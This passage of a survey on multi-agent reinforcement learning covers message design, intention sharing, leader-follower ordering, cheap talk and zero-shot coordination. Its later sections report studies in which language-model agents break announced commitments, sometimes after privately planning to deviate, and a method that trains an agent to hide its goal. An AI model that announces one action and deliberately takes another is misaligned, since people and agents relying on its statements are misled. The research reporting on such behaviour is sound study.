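CA-MAMBA, introduced in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, October 2026), sends a smaller part of the memory. Each agent has a copy of a world model whose state has two parts. The first, h, accumulates history, and the second, z, is a sample of what the history doesn't determine, inferred from h and the current observation. Each agent sends its previous action and previous z, and the receiver combines the incoming messages using attention and uses the result to update its own h. Each z has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so it takes at most 160 bits.

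The world model learns by reconstructing the observation and predicting the reward and a safety cost. Training also penalizes the gap between z inferred with the current observation and z predicted without it. Since the agents exchange past actions, a receiver learns what its teammates did and how they interpret the situation, but not what they will do next.

Shmueli and Shperberg tested the messages by switching them off whenever the agents acted, but leaving them on during the world model's training and the simulated practice. Each agent controlled some of the joints of one simulated robot. The figures are mean reward and standard deviation over three runs.

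| Robot | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | 1836 ± 678 | 1491 ± 80 |
| Ant, four agents | 1574 ± 304 | 1657 ± 162 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 2527 ± 229 | 982 ± 1303 |

Only the HalfCheetah shows a large drop, and its runs without messages varied enormously. The agents had also trained with messages, so part of the drop may come from losing an input they had learned to rely on. Agents trained without messages from the start might do better than these agents did when their messages were removed.

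### The relevance objection

A reconstruction loss weights each part of the observation by how much it varies, whether or not any agent needs it. Suppose A observes two independent numbers, the door, d = ±1, and the brightness of the hall, u = ±10, with both signs equally likely, and can send one bit. Sending the brightness leaves a squared error of 1, because the decoder's best guess for the door is 0, while sending the door leaves a squared error of 100. The autoencoder will therefore send the brightness, and B, which only needs the door, will be right half the time. Putting both numbers on the same scale would make the two errors equal, but a real camera image has thousands of numbers, and the door may account for only a handful of them.

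The value bound of Jayalath and colleagues allows this loss when the door determines whether a delivery succeeds, because V then changes steeply with d and K is large.

Too much detail can do harm even when agents receive the decisive fact. Guan and colleagues trained agents at the traffic junction with three ranges of sight and no messages. Agents that could see one cell around them learned better policies than both agents that saw only their own cell and agents that saw the whole map. The extra information must have made learning harder, as with full sharing in Liu and colleagues' Grid3x3 test.

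MASIA deals with excess detail by letting the receiver select what to use. Each agent has a small network, trained on reward, that multiplies every entry of the merged vector z by a weight between 0 and 1. At the junction, two cars in similar situations far from the crossing learned to weight z almost identically. The receiver still can't recover information that the sender left out, such as a door.

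The sender can select too, if its loss takes the task into account. In the example, multiplying the door's squared error by more than 100 makes the autoencoder send the door. *M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) learns such weights instead of setting them by hand. A network scores the importance of each entry in the sender's observation, and the sender transmits the top-scoring entries, multiplied by their scores, with the rest set to zero. The receiver uses attention to merge the messages into a summary, which is trained with two losses alongside the reward. The first is the error in rebuilding the full state from these incomplete messages. The second is the error in inferring the team's actions between two successive summaries. This second loss favours things the agents can affect over things they can't, such as the brightness of the hall.

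Sun and colleagues train the scores by making a trial update of all the other networks, measuring the combined loss afterwards, and adjusting the scores to lower it. Sending 60% of the information worked better than sending 80% or 40%. Sending 40% chosen by score even worked better than sending 60% chosen at random.

Sun and colleagues report efficiency, meaning the gain over agents without messages divided by the share of information sent. M2I2 sent about 60% and MASIA 100%, so multiplying by those shares recovers the gains themselves:

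| Benchmark | Efficiency, M2I2 | Efficiency, MASIA | Gain, M2I2 | Gain, MASIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway (win rate, points) | 165.6 | 98.6 | 99 | 99 |
| Predator-prey (score) | 55.8 | 32.5 | 33 | 33 |
| StarCraft (win rate, points) | 98.7 | 46.5 | 59 | 47 |
| StarCraft maps that need communication (win rate, points) | 59.3 | 28.5 | 36 | 29 |

In the first two benchmarks M2I2's whole advantage is that it sends less. In the StarCraft battles its agents also won more often.

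A third reply is to add the decisive facts to what the message must predict. BEPAL does this with its chosen targets. Shmueli and Shperberg likewise added the prediction of safety costs to their world model, because otherwise nothing would push the state to include them. Prediction errors are a less reliable filter. They remove whatever is constant but keep whatever is unpredictable, which can include a flickering lamp as well as a door, even though the lamp matters much less.

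Each of these replies makes communication depend on the task again, and if the sender does the selecting, its messages are harder to reuse for other tasks. Scores learned for deliveries, for example, may hide entries that stock-counting needs. Selection at the receiver avoids this because each new policy can learn its own weights over the same frozen message, provided the channel has enough capacity for the message to include what the policy needs, such as the door.

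## Messages that state intentions

When two robots see the same things and no convention determines who goes where, a useful message must be about the future. Designers have tried four forms of such messages, which differ in how much the sender has to work out before sending one.

| Form | Example | What the sender must compute |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | "Turning left now" | Its action, before the message goes out |
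| Action probabilities, or policy fingerprint | Left 0.7, straight on 0.2, wait 0.1 | Nothing extra, because its policy already produces them |
| Goal | "Bay 2" | A destination, or a later state of the world |
| Planned path | A list of points from here to bay 2 | A route, or a simulation of its next several steps |

### From one action to a whole path

*Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives a simple case of the next-action form. A car on a highway announces its next maneuver to a car that wants to merge. When the highway car was going to stay in its lane, the merging car learned the same behavior with or without the announcement. When the highway car was going to change lanes, the merging car waited for the lane to clear if it received the announcement, but merged behind the highway car if it didn't. In one such case, its average reward was 3.62 with the announcement and 3.14 without,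 and it never crashed either way. The highway car followed a fixed script, so its announcements were always true.

A goal can be more than a place. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *Unveiling Decision Intention for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent's intention as the coming state that matters most for finishing the task. They measure how much a state s matters by what the agent would lose, on average, by acting at random there:

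PI(s) = (1/|U|) Σᵤ [maxᵥ Q(s, v) − Q(s, u)],

where U is the set of actions and Q(s, u) is the expected future reward after action u. A doorway would score high if most wrong moves there ruin the delivery. Their system generates these states for human readers, and the agents never send them to each other.

In *Spatial Intention Maps for Multi-Agent Mobile Manipulation*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2021) compared messages that state paths with messages that state goals. Teams of four simulated robots carried objects to a corner of a room. Each robot broadcast the waypoints of the path it was following, and the receivers drew that path on an overhead map, brightest at the sender's position and fainter towards the far end. A robot picks a new destination while the others are still driving, so the movements they announced are usually still under way when it uses their messages. The robots already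 had each other's positions and headings, so the messages added only the paths. The figures give the number of objects gathered, out of 20, averaged over five trained policies.

| Environment | Path drawn on the map | Goal as coordinates | No intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 18.86 | 18.15 | 15.58 |
| Doors | 19.57 | 14.07 | 13.96 |
| Tunnels | 19.00 | 12.43 | 11.89 |
| Rooms | 19.52 | 17.55 | 16.56 |

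Where doors or tunnels admit one robot at a time, sending goal coordinates hardly helped, but sending the sender's path as a line on a map did. Most of the difference came from the format. A straight line from the sender to its goal generally worked about as well as the true path, even though it contains only the sender's position and goal, which the receivers of coordinates also had. A network that processes images can use a line on a map far more easily than a pair of numbers.

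### Policy fingerprints

Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, introduced NeurComm, whose messages include fingerprints to deal with a problem of training. While A and B learn together, A's policy keeps changing. What B experiences after its own action a_B depends on that policy:

p(s′ | s, a_B) = Σ π_A(a_A | s) p(s′ | s, a_A, a_B), summed over A's actions a_A.

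When π_A changes, the left side changes too, even though the warehouse does not, so B's old experience misleads it. If B receives A's action probabilities as an input, it can tell one version of A from another.

In the full message, mₜ = (sₜ, πₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁), the local state s is current, but the fingerprint π and the hidden state h come from the previous step because agents exchange messages before they decide. The fingerprint therefore shows what the sender was inclined to do one step earlier, and it indicates the sender's current intention only when those inclinations change slowly.

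Chu and colleagues tested this on a platoon of eight vehicles and on networks of traffic lights. After training, they ran each method for 50 episodes. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Task | No messages (IA2C) | Fingerprint only | State and hidden state (CommNet) | All three (NeurComm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon catching up | −261.7 | −57.8 | −95.6 | −94.6 |
| Platoon slowing down | −2209 | −697.9 | −950.8 | −934.7 |
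| Traffic lights, grid | −160.2 | −155.9 | −165.1 | −136.1 |
| Traffic lights, Monaco | −369.7 | −359.4 | −263.0 | −226.3 |

In the platoon, the fingerprint alone beat every longer message. At the traffic lights it added very little by itself, and the full message did best. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may not help in easy tasks that need fast reactions. The age of the fingerprint may also matter, because vehicles in the platoon acted every 0.1 seconds and traffic lights every 5 seconds, so a neighbour's last probabilities were much more recent in the platoon. Nobody has tested that explanation. The platoon scores also vary widely because a single collision subtracts 1,000 points.

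### Intention Sharing, step by step

*Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Sung, 2021) describes agents that build their messages from a simulated future. At step t, an agent has its observation oₜ, its chosen action aₜ, and the messages mₜ₋₁ that all agents sent one step earlier.

1. It predicts the other agents' actions from its own observation: â′ₜ = f_a(oₜ).
2. It predicts its next observation: ôₜ₊₁ = oₜ + f_o(oₜ, aₜ, â′ₜ). The network f_o supplies only the change, which reduces errors early in training.
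3. It runs its own policy on the predicted observation to get its next action: âₜ₊₁ = π(ôₜ₊₁, mₜ₋₁).
4. It repeats these steps from each new prediction until it has a trajectory of H steps, τ₁, …, τ_H. Each τ is an observation paired with an action. The pair τ₁ is real and the rest are imagined.
5. It gives each step a weight αₕ by comparing it with the messages it has received. The attention formula is the same as TarMAC's, with the query q = W_Q mₜ₋₁ and the keys kₕ = W_K τₕ.
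6. It sends the weighted sum mₜ = Σₕ αₕ W_V τₕ.

The received messages stay the same throughout the simulation. They go out of date as the imagined steps advance, but predicting future messages caused larger errors.

The two predictors, f_a and f_o, learn from the other agents' actual actions and the agent's actual next observation, so the simulation has to resemble the real future. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V learn from the reward, through gradients from every agent's policy. The message, a vector of five numbers in one task and three in the others, is therefore in a code that only agents trained together can read. Although it is computed from a plan, it is no easier to interpret than a hidden state.

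### What the agents gained

Kim and colleagues compared the method with five others over ten random seeds, using H = 5. They ran it in six settings:

- Two, three or four predators chase nine prey. With four, it takes two predators together to catch one.
- Three agents each have to reach their own landmark without colliding.
- Three or four cars cross a junction, each on a route that the other cars don't know.

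Intention Sharing did best in all six tasks. In the four-predator task, it was the only method that beat agents without messages. In the other five, three methods with learned messages, DIAL, TarMAC and ATOC, also beat them. Agents that sent their raw observations and actions did about as well as agents that sent no messages.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the agents benefited from sending their imagined trajectories or only from imagining them. Agents that fed the trajectories into their own policies and sent nothing did worse than agents using Intention Sharing, with both two and three predators. The test doesn't cover four predators, where the method's advantage was most distinctive.

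Choosing which step of the plan to send also mattered. When Kim and colleagues replaced the attention weights with a plain average in the four-predator task, the agents learned faster than agents without messages but ended up performing at a similar level.

### Why the raw observations failed

In the predator-prey tasks, every predator already saw the positions of all the predators and prey, so a message that repeated them could add almost nothing. Messages that state intentions should be more useful than observations in this situation, as with the two robots that both see everything. These results therefore can't show that intentions are more useful in general.

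At the junction, a car's observation included its own route, which the other cars could not see and which stayed the same until it arrived. The raw message contained that route but still didn't help. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to messages arriving one step late. A delay matters for positions, which change at every step, but it doesn't obviously explain why sending the route didn't help, since the route was still correct one step later.

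Messages in DIAL and TarMAC helped at the junction, even though they contained no more information about the future than the raw message and arrived just as late. This suggests that the sender's current knowledge was probably useful and that the problem was the form of the raw message. It mixed the route with positions the receiver already knew, whereas the learned messages were only three numbers long and had been shaped by the receivers' errors. Too much irrelevant input also slowed learning in earlier examples, such as the cars that saw the whole map in Guan and colleagues' junction.

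The cleanest control would be Intention Sharing with a horizon of H = 1, which keeps the learned encoding but removes the future steps. Kim and colleagues did not test this horizon, but they tried 3, 5 and 7, all of which ended above the baseline.

They recorded how much weight the agents gave to each step. An even split would give each step 0.20. With three predators, they compared the full view with a version in which a predator could locate only nearby teammates.

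| View | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Partial | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Under the full view, the agents gave the most weight to the present and the farthest step, and under the partial view, to the present and the next step. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that observations matter more when agents see less. But the weight on the present rose only slightly under the partial view. Mainly, some weight shifted from the end of the plan to its beginning, and under both views about two thirds of the total went to imagined steps.

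### A 24-bit plan against one bit

The largest reported advantage for plans is in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025). Two agents on a grid must end up on different goals within 200 steps, and each sees only objects within two cells. In one version, the agent simulates three steps ahead and turns the result into a message. In the other, the policy network outputs a message directly, and the reward alone determines its meaning. The figures are success rates.

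| Grid | No messages | Direct message | Plan message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15×15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

A plan message had 24 bits (eight symbols with eight possible values each), while the direct message had one bit.

Hill and colleagues tried wider direct channels, but these failed to train. The only direct channels to exceed 1% success used a single symbol with two or three possible values. A two-bit channel failed, as did one with four symbols of 100 values each, which is slightly larger than the plan's channel. The extra bits alone therefore don't explain the result. Something about the plan design made a wide channel trainable, which is a real finding but a different one from the finding in the paper's title.

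No version sent observations, so the experiment never tested the title's contrast between plans and percepts. A fair comparison would have included something like Lin and colleagues' autoencoder, which gave each observation message its own training signal and so avoided the difficulty that made the wide direct channels fail.

The winning message also may not have been a plan. Intention Sharing trains its predictor to match what the agent later observes. In Hill and colleagues' system, the "world model" learns only from the reward, and training never compares its simulated states with real ones. Even the first simulated action is a separate random draw from the policy, so an agent can simulate a step left while it steps right. The simulation may only add network layers between the observation and the message. Comparing the simulated actions with the ones the agent went on to take would show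 whether the message was a plan.

The zeros in the first column also look odd. Agents know their own coordinates, remember their last four observations, and can see whether a nearby goal is free. They should be able to solve the task without messages by sweeping the grid and stopping on the first free goal, with agent 2 giving way if both arrive together. A full sweep of a 10×10 grid takes around 30 steps. A score of zero therefore reflects a failure to learn, and the table measures which design trained successfully more than what the agents needed to tell each other.

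### Observations first, intentions second

Nothing forces a designer to choose. IntNet, from Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, in *IntNet*, sends both kinds of message in two rounds within each time step. In the opening round, each car sends an encoding of what its sensors show and its fingerprint from the previous step. It then predicts its next observations and works out what its policy would do in each:

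ôₜ₊ₕ = f(ôₜ₊ₕ₋₁, the other cars' fingerprints for the step before),

fpₜ₊ₕ = π(· | ôₜ₊ₕ, the other cars' messages).

For h = 1, the prediction starts from the real observation. In the second round, the car sends the resulting fingerprints for up to H steps ahead. Each fingerprint is a list of probabilities for five known manoeuvres, such as braking or changing lane to the left, whereas Intention Sharing uses a compressed vector.

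The tests used three simulated road layouts with three or four communicating cars. The figures are the percentage of episodes in which all of these cars reached their destinations, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 62.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
| CommNet | 64.1 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| IC3Net | 59.5 | 70.7 | 10.5 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 | 75.4 | 66.1 |
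| IntNet | 97.1 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

The margin is widest in lane merging, where one car has to make room for another and intentions ought to matter most. But IntNet differs from the methods it was compared with in several ways, including the fingerprints, the observation predictor and how it combines messages, and Parada and colleagues didn't test a version without the second round. They did vary the scheduler, which decides which cars talk to each other, and the prediction horizon. The scheduler cut the links in use to 41% and left success about the same (88.2%, against 86.3% with every link open). In lane merging, performance fell when cars predicted more than two steps ahead, presumably because errors build up with each prediction.

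*SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison in a different system. At a simulated four-way intersection without traffic lights, half of the 90 vehicles can communicate. These vehicles always receive each other's positions, speeds and routes. Each then chooses "stop" or "go" and sends that word with a time stamp. Switching off only the intention messages changed the results over 45 episodes as follows.

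| | With intentions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that got across | 97.53% | 90.77% |
| Vehicles in a collision | 0.10% | 1.22% |
| Mean time to cross, seconds | 35.28 | 35.85 |

Collisions rose about twelvefold when one bit of content was missing. This is good evidence that an intention can add something to shared observations. The intention also takes fewer resources than any simulated trajectory.

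Here, though, the vehicles interpret messages using a hand-written rule rather than a learned network. Each vehicle ranks the "go" requests available to it, mainly by waiting time and traffic, and keeps its own only if its route doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked request. Otherwise it stops. A vehicle may therefore withdraw its "go" a moment after sending it, and the scheme works because every vehicle applies the same rule. Fan and colleagues measured the combined value of the message and the rule.

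### Guessing the intention instead

An agent doesn't need to send its intentions if the other agents can predict them. Wu and colleagues trained a network to predict the other robots' paths from the current map and a record of where each robot had recently driven. Robots that used these predictions did almost as well as robots that received the real paths. They did worse with predictions made without the driving record, or with the record alone. Predicting paths takes extra computation, and the robots have to be able to track each other. It no doubt also helped that the robots all shared one policy, so the network had to learn only that policy's behavior.

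Language models have done worse at this. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents do household tasks in a simulator. The agents could share what they knew about objects but never their plans. In some runs, each agent also had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. This lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. Seeing the partner's current action was more useful because it reduced wasted effort for every model. The study didn't test stated intentions, so it shows only that requiring agents to predict a partner's next action is a poor substitute for giving them information in this setting.

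In *MECoBench* (2026), language-model agents could write anything to each other. Messages about plans and locations were consistently associated with better results, while reports of objects found had mixed effects. Specific requests, such as asking a partner to check a particular place, were associated with the largest gains. However, the paper classified messages by keyword search, and the agents chose when to send each kind. Agents that were already doing well may simply have had clearer plans to share.

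## When a stated intention misleads the receiver

An agent can announce an action honestly and then do something else. This happens even in teams that share one reward, because agents change their plans in response to each other and to what they see. If agents have different interests, a sender may also gain when the receiver believes a false announcement.

### Two robots that both give way

Suppose the two warehouse robots must again take different bays. Each tosses a coin to choose a provisional bay, both announce their choices, and each switches if the other has announced the same bay.

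| A's draft | B's draft | A goes to | B goes to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay 1 | Bay 1 | Bay 2 | Bay 2 | Clash |
| Bay 1 | Bay 2 | Bay 1 | Bay 2 | Success |
| Bay 2 | Bay 1 | Bay 2 | Bay 1 | Success |
| Bay 2 | Bay 2 | Bay 1 | Bay 1 | Clash |

The four cases are equally likely, so the robots succeed half the time, no more often than without messages. If only B may revise, B moves out of the way in the first and last cases, and the robots always succeed.

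*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a review of the economics of costless messages, calls this kind of failure a "sidewalk shuffle" and notes that it disappears if the two sides only want to coordinate and can talk for long enough. For example, the robots could toss their coins again after each clash and announce the new drafts. The chance that they still clash would then halve with every round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, but each round takes time.

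*Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (Liu, Wan et al., 2021) calls the mismatch between announced and final actions "message deceiving", although the agents need not have lied. In its example, two agents at a crossroads both announce that they will wait. Each learns that the other plans to give way, so both move and collide.

### Letting one agent commit first

The remedy Liu, Wan and colleagues propose is one-sided sharing. Let ũ₁ and ũ₂ be the two agents' drafts, o₁ and o₂ their observations, and u₁ and u₂ their final actions. With full sharing,

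u₁ = π(o₁, ũ₂), u₂ = π(o₂, ũ₁),

so each agent responds to a draft that the other may already have dropped. With one-sided sharing,

u₁ = π(o₁), u₂ = π(o₂, u₁).

Agent 1 leads, and agent 2 responds to what agent 1 will actually do.

A larger team needs an ordering without loops. In the paper's method, IS-LFF, the agents build one at every time step:

1. Agent i uses attention to compute a weight wᵢⱼ for how much its decision depends on each other agent j. Its weights add up to 1.
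2. Each agent gets a score, the sum of the other agents' weights on it minus the sum of its own weights on them. The agent with the highest score becomes a leader.
3. The remaining agents join below the agents they depend on most, or start trees of their own.
4. Leaders choose their actions and send them down the tree. Each follower decides once it knows the actions of everyone above it, and then keeps to its decision.

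The main test was a hunt with eight predators and eight prey on a 10×10 grid. Two adjacent predators earned the team a reward of 10 if they attempted a catch together, but a lone attempt brought a penalty. Intention Sharing, Kim and colleagues' method of sending imagined futures, failed to solve this task. IS-LFF learned it reliably at every penalty tested, over five random seeds, and outperformed the other methods on four StarCraft II maps.

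Liu, Wan and colleagues tested how much the ordering mattered by replacing the learned trees with other patterns. With a penalty of 2.25, agents that shared intentions mutually through attention failed, as did agents without messages. Random trees gave unstable results. Agents in a fixed line, who decided one after another in the same order every time, solved the task. They learned faster than IS-LFF at first, though IS-LFF ended with a higher score. Most of the benefit in this task therefore seems to come from having any consistent order.

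A fixed order is slow, since the last of ten agents in a line has to wait for nine decisions. Limiting the depth of the trees in IS-LFF shortened communication considerably, but if the limit was too low, agents had hardly any intentions from others to respond to.

The second problem is that the leader may know less than its followers. In *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026), the first agent commits using only local information. Suppose B's parcel has to go to one particular bay, and only B knows which. If A leads, it takes that bay half the time and the delivery fails, whereas the robots always succeed if B leads. IS-LFF eases this problem by also sharing encoded observations with all agents before they decide.

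Another solution is to choose a new order for each situation. In *Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022), agents exchange encoded observations, then compare the estimated value of their intentions to settle who decides first. In *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (2026), a higher-level policy chooses among all possible orders based on the current state. That is manageable for three agents, which have six possible orders, but ten agents have more than 3.6 million.

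### Plans that new information overtakes

Having agents choose their plans in order keeps them from revising those plans in response to each other, but they may still have to revise when they learn something new about the world. This becomes more likely the further ahead a plan extends.

In *Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning*, Yang, Cao and Sartoretti (2023) studied robots that map a quantity such as gas concentration across a square with sides of length 1. The robots pool their measurements, and each can travel only a limited distance. In one conventional method, the robots plan in turn, and each treats the paths already planned as fixed. Each robot then travels 0.2 along its path, updates the map and plans again. The figures below are for three robots that can each travel a distance of 3.

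| Length of the shared path | Uncertainty left in the important areas (lower is better) | Average distance between the endpoints of successive paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 16.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 56.0 | 0.39 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 151.6 | 0.61 |

If a robot kept to its path and only extended it at each replanning step, the endpoint would move by at most about 0.3. Robots must therefore often have changed course when the paths were longest. Yang and colleagues conclude that sharing these paths hurt the team because robots planned around routes their teammates never took.

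That explanation is plausible, but the experiment lengthened the robots' own planning horizon along with their messages. The planner picks the best of a limited sample of paths, and it may choose worse paths when they are long. A test in which robots planned far ahead but shared only the first part of their plans would separate the two causes.

Yang and colleagues' own method sends a probability distribution instead of a path. Each robot samples eight possible routes from its policy, fits a Gaussian to the positions along them, and sends the mean and covariance, a total of five distinct numbers in two dimensions. The receivers sum these distributions into a map, and a learned attention network weights each part of it.

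With this method, the remaining uncertainty was 9.65 when the sampled routes were three steps long, 8.43 at six steps and 8.92 at nine, compared with 13.39 for a planner of the same design without the intention map. The distributions changed more from one message to the next as the routes grew longer, so the robots' plans were no steadier, but the receivers could still use plans that were partly wrong. When the Gaussian summarized only the routes' endpoints, three steps worked better than six or nine.

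A single Gaussian can still mislead. Suppose a robot is equally likely to go to a bay at −1 or a bay at +1 along a wall. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, so it gives the empty spot between the bays about 1.6 times the probability density of either bay.

A follow-up paper, *AID* (Lew, Cao and colleagues, 2025), keeps the Gaussian message but changes how robots produce the plan it is based on. The 2023 method simulates a route one step at a time, which lets errors build up. AID uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines a whole eight-step path at once. The model first learns to imitate an existing planner and then improves by reinforcement learning. At each decision, a robot generates five paths, uses them to build its message, and follows the best one for two steps before planning again.

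Lew and colleagues tested AID on 100 new maps, measuring remaining uncertainty and total planning time. AID reduced uncertainty by up to 17% compared with a conventional planner whose robots plan in turn. Its clear improvement over the 2023 method was in speed. With three robots, planning time fell from 38.6 to 13.0 seconds, while uncertainty fell only from 28.5 to 27.5. Neither measure shows whether robots followed their announced paths more closely.

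### When the speaker gains from being believed

Robots from rival companies may not share a reward. Their announcements are then *cheap talk*, which means messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin argue that such messages can still be informative, because a misinformed listener may act in a way that also hurts the speaker. They give two tests for an announced intention:

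- It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then.
- It is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker does best by carrying it out.

The announcement "I am going to bay 2" passes both tests when A and B are rewarded only for taking different bays. The economist Robert Aumann devised a game in which an announcement passes only the second test. In a warehouse version, two robots can lift a heavy pallet together or carry parcels separately. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

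| | B goes to the pallet | B carries parcels |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to the pallet** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A carries parcels** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If A plans to go to the pallet, it wants B to come too, because A then earns 9 instead of 0. If A plans to carry parcels, it still wants B to go to the pallet, because A earns 8 with the aisles to itself and 7 if B carries parcels too. A would therefore announce "pallet" in both cases, and Aumann concluded that the announcement conveys no information.

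B's decision depends on the probability p that A really goes to the pallet. Going there earns B 9p on average, and carrying parcels earns 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p, so B should go only if p is above 7/8.

Farrell and Rabin thought this argument had merit but suspected that talk would help anyway. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) tested whether it did, using three versions of the game with students in Barcelona. Without messages, players chose the risky joint action 35% of the time. When one player sent a message before choosing an action, 94% of receivers who were told that the sender would choose the joint action chose it too, and 94% of those senders kept their word.

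The result changed when everyone knew that the sender had to choose an action before writing the message. Players then took the joint action only 52% of the time after such a message, and their behavior was statistically indistinguishable from play without messages. This matters for artificial agents because methods that send intentions usually compute the plan before the message. But Charness's subjects were people, and trained agents may respond to the order differently.

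Messages had little effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Senders announced cooperation 80% of the time, but players defected 90% of the time. Announcing cooperation fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests in that game.

Language models also act against their announcements in games of this kind. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned announcements to nine models, told them what the other players had announced, and then let them choose an action. The models departed from their announcements, which they had not chosen themselves, in 56.6% of scenarios.

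In a second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three models plan in private, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds. The models broke from 0% to 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it announced in a game where the group's reward depended on the lowest effort by any member. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had usually stated in their private plans that they would deviate.

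False announcements did not always hurt the group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, agents using Llama 4 Maverick announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99 each. GPT-5.2 agents deviated from their announcements about as often, but they announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, and earned 2.00. In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds.

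### Showing or hiding a goal through movement

An agent's movements also give information about its goal, whatever it announces. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent, Alice, to make its goal easier or harder to infer in this way. Alice maximizes

J = E[r] + β I(a; g | s),

where r is its own reward and I(a; g | s) is the number of bits that its action a reveals about its goal g to an observer who knows the state s. A positive β rewards Alice for showing its goal, and a negative β rewards it for hiding it. At a crossing with two equally likely goals, turning left for one and right for the other reveals one bit. Going straight on for both reveals nothing.

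Strouse and colleagues first used a 5×5 grid with a goal in each upper corner. When β was positive, Alice learned to turn towards the goal immediately. When β was negative, Alice went up as far as possible before turning, which hid the goal without lengthening the route. A second agent, Bob, had to infer the goal by watching Alice, and took about 30% longer to reach it when Alice was hiding it.

In another game, Alice had to fetch a key before opening one of two doors. It could take a key that fitted only its own door, or go further for a master key that fitted both. With a negative β, Alice went for the master key from about half of its starting positions. Bob had a shorter path to the doors, and when Alice wasn't hiding its goal, Bob nearly always reached the right door no later than Alice. With a negative β, this fell to much less than half the time.

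Alice learned this without meeting Bob, so a designer can use the method before knowing who the partner or rival will be. But a partner with a simple network may fail to infer Alice's goal even when her movements reveal it in principle.

### Checking a report and checking a promise

Agents can still lie when they send observations instead of intentions. If A wants bay 1 for itself, it can report that the door is shut whatever its camera shows. This report is not self-signaling either, and a broken camera could produce the same false report even when A has no motive to deceive.

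But the door is either open or shut when A sends its report. B can check the report against another robot's camera, or look for itself when it next passes, as long as the door hasn't moved since. Some observations are harder to check, such as A's reading of its own battery.

When A announces that it will go to bay 2, no sensor can confirm it yet. A's movements may give early evidence, but an agent trained like the hiding version of Alice would withhold that evidence for as long as possible. B finds out for certain only when A arrives or goes elsewhere, and by then B may have committed to a bay. If A goes elsewhere, B can't tell from that alone whether A lied or found bay 2 blocked.

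B can still learn from A's record over many deliveries. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reliable past behavior, reputation and repeated interaction among the possible sources of credibility. Suppose reliable robots drop one announced plan in ten for good reasons, unreliable ones drop five in ten, and B initially considers A equally likely to be either kind. One dropped plan makes the odds 5 to 1 that A is unreliable. Each plan A keeps divides those odds by 1.8, so three kept plans more than cancel one dropped plan. A robot that drops its announced plans only when a bay is especially valuable could therefore keep a good record.

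## Working with partners not met in training

A robot can judge whether a partner does what it said it would do only if it understands the partner's messages. Two robots from different companies that meet at a loading bay may not understand each other's messages, because each learned to communicate with its own teammates.

*Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of designing an agent that can join teammates it has never met. In Cope and McBurney's *Joining the Conversation* (2023), the newcomer must succeed at a set of tasks with teammates drawn at random from a pool of competent agents. *Zero-shot coordination* has no such pool. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, describe it as the problem of finding a training method whose separate runs produce agents that work together at their first meeting.

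*Cross-play* is the usual test for zero-shot coordination. Train n pairs separately, and let J(i, j) be the reward when the sender from run i works with the receiver from run j. Then

self-play score = (1/n) Σ J(i, i),

cross-play score = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ J(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j.

The difference between the two shows how much of the reward depended on having trained together.

### Misread messages and unexpected behaviour

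A low cross-play score can have two causes. Robot B may misread robot A's message, for example by taking the bit for "shut" to mean "open". Or B may read "I am going to bay 2" correctly and still block the aisle, because the partners B trained with always let the robot on the left go first and A does not.

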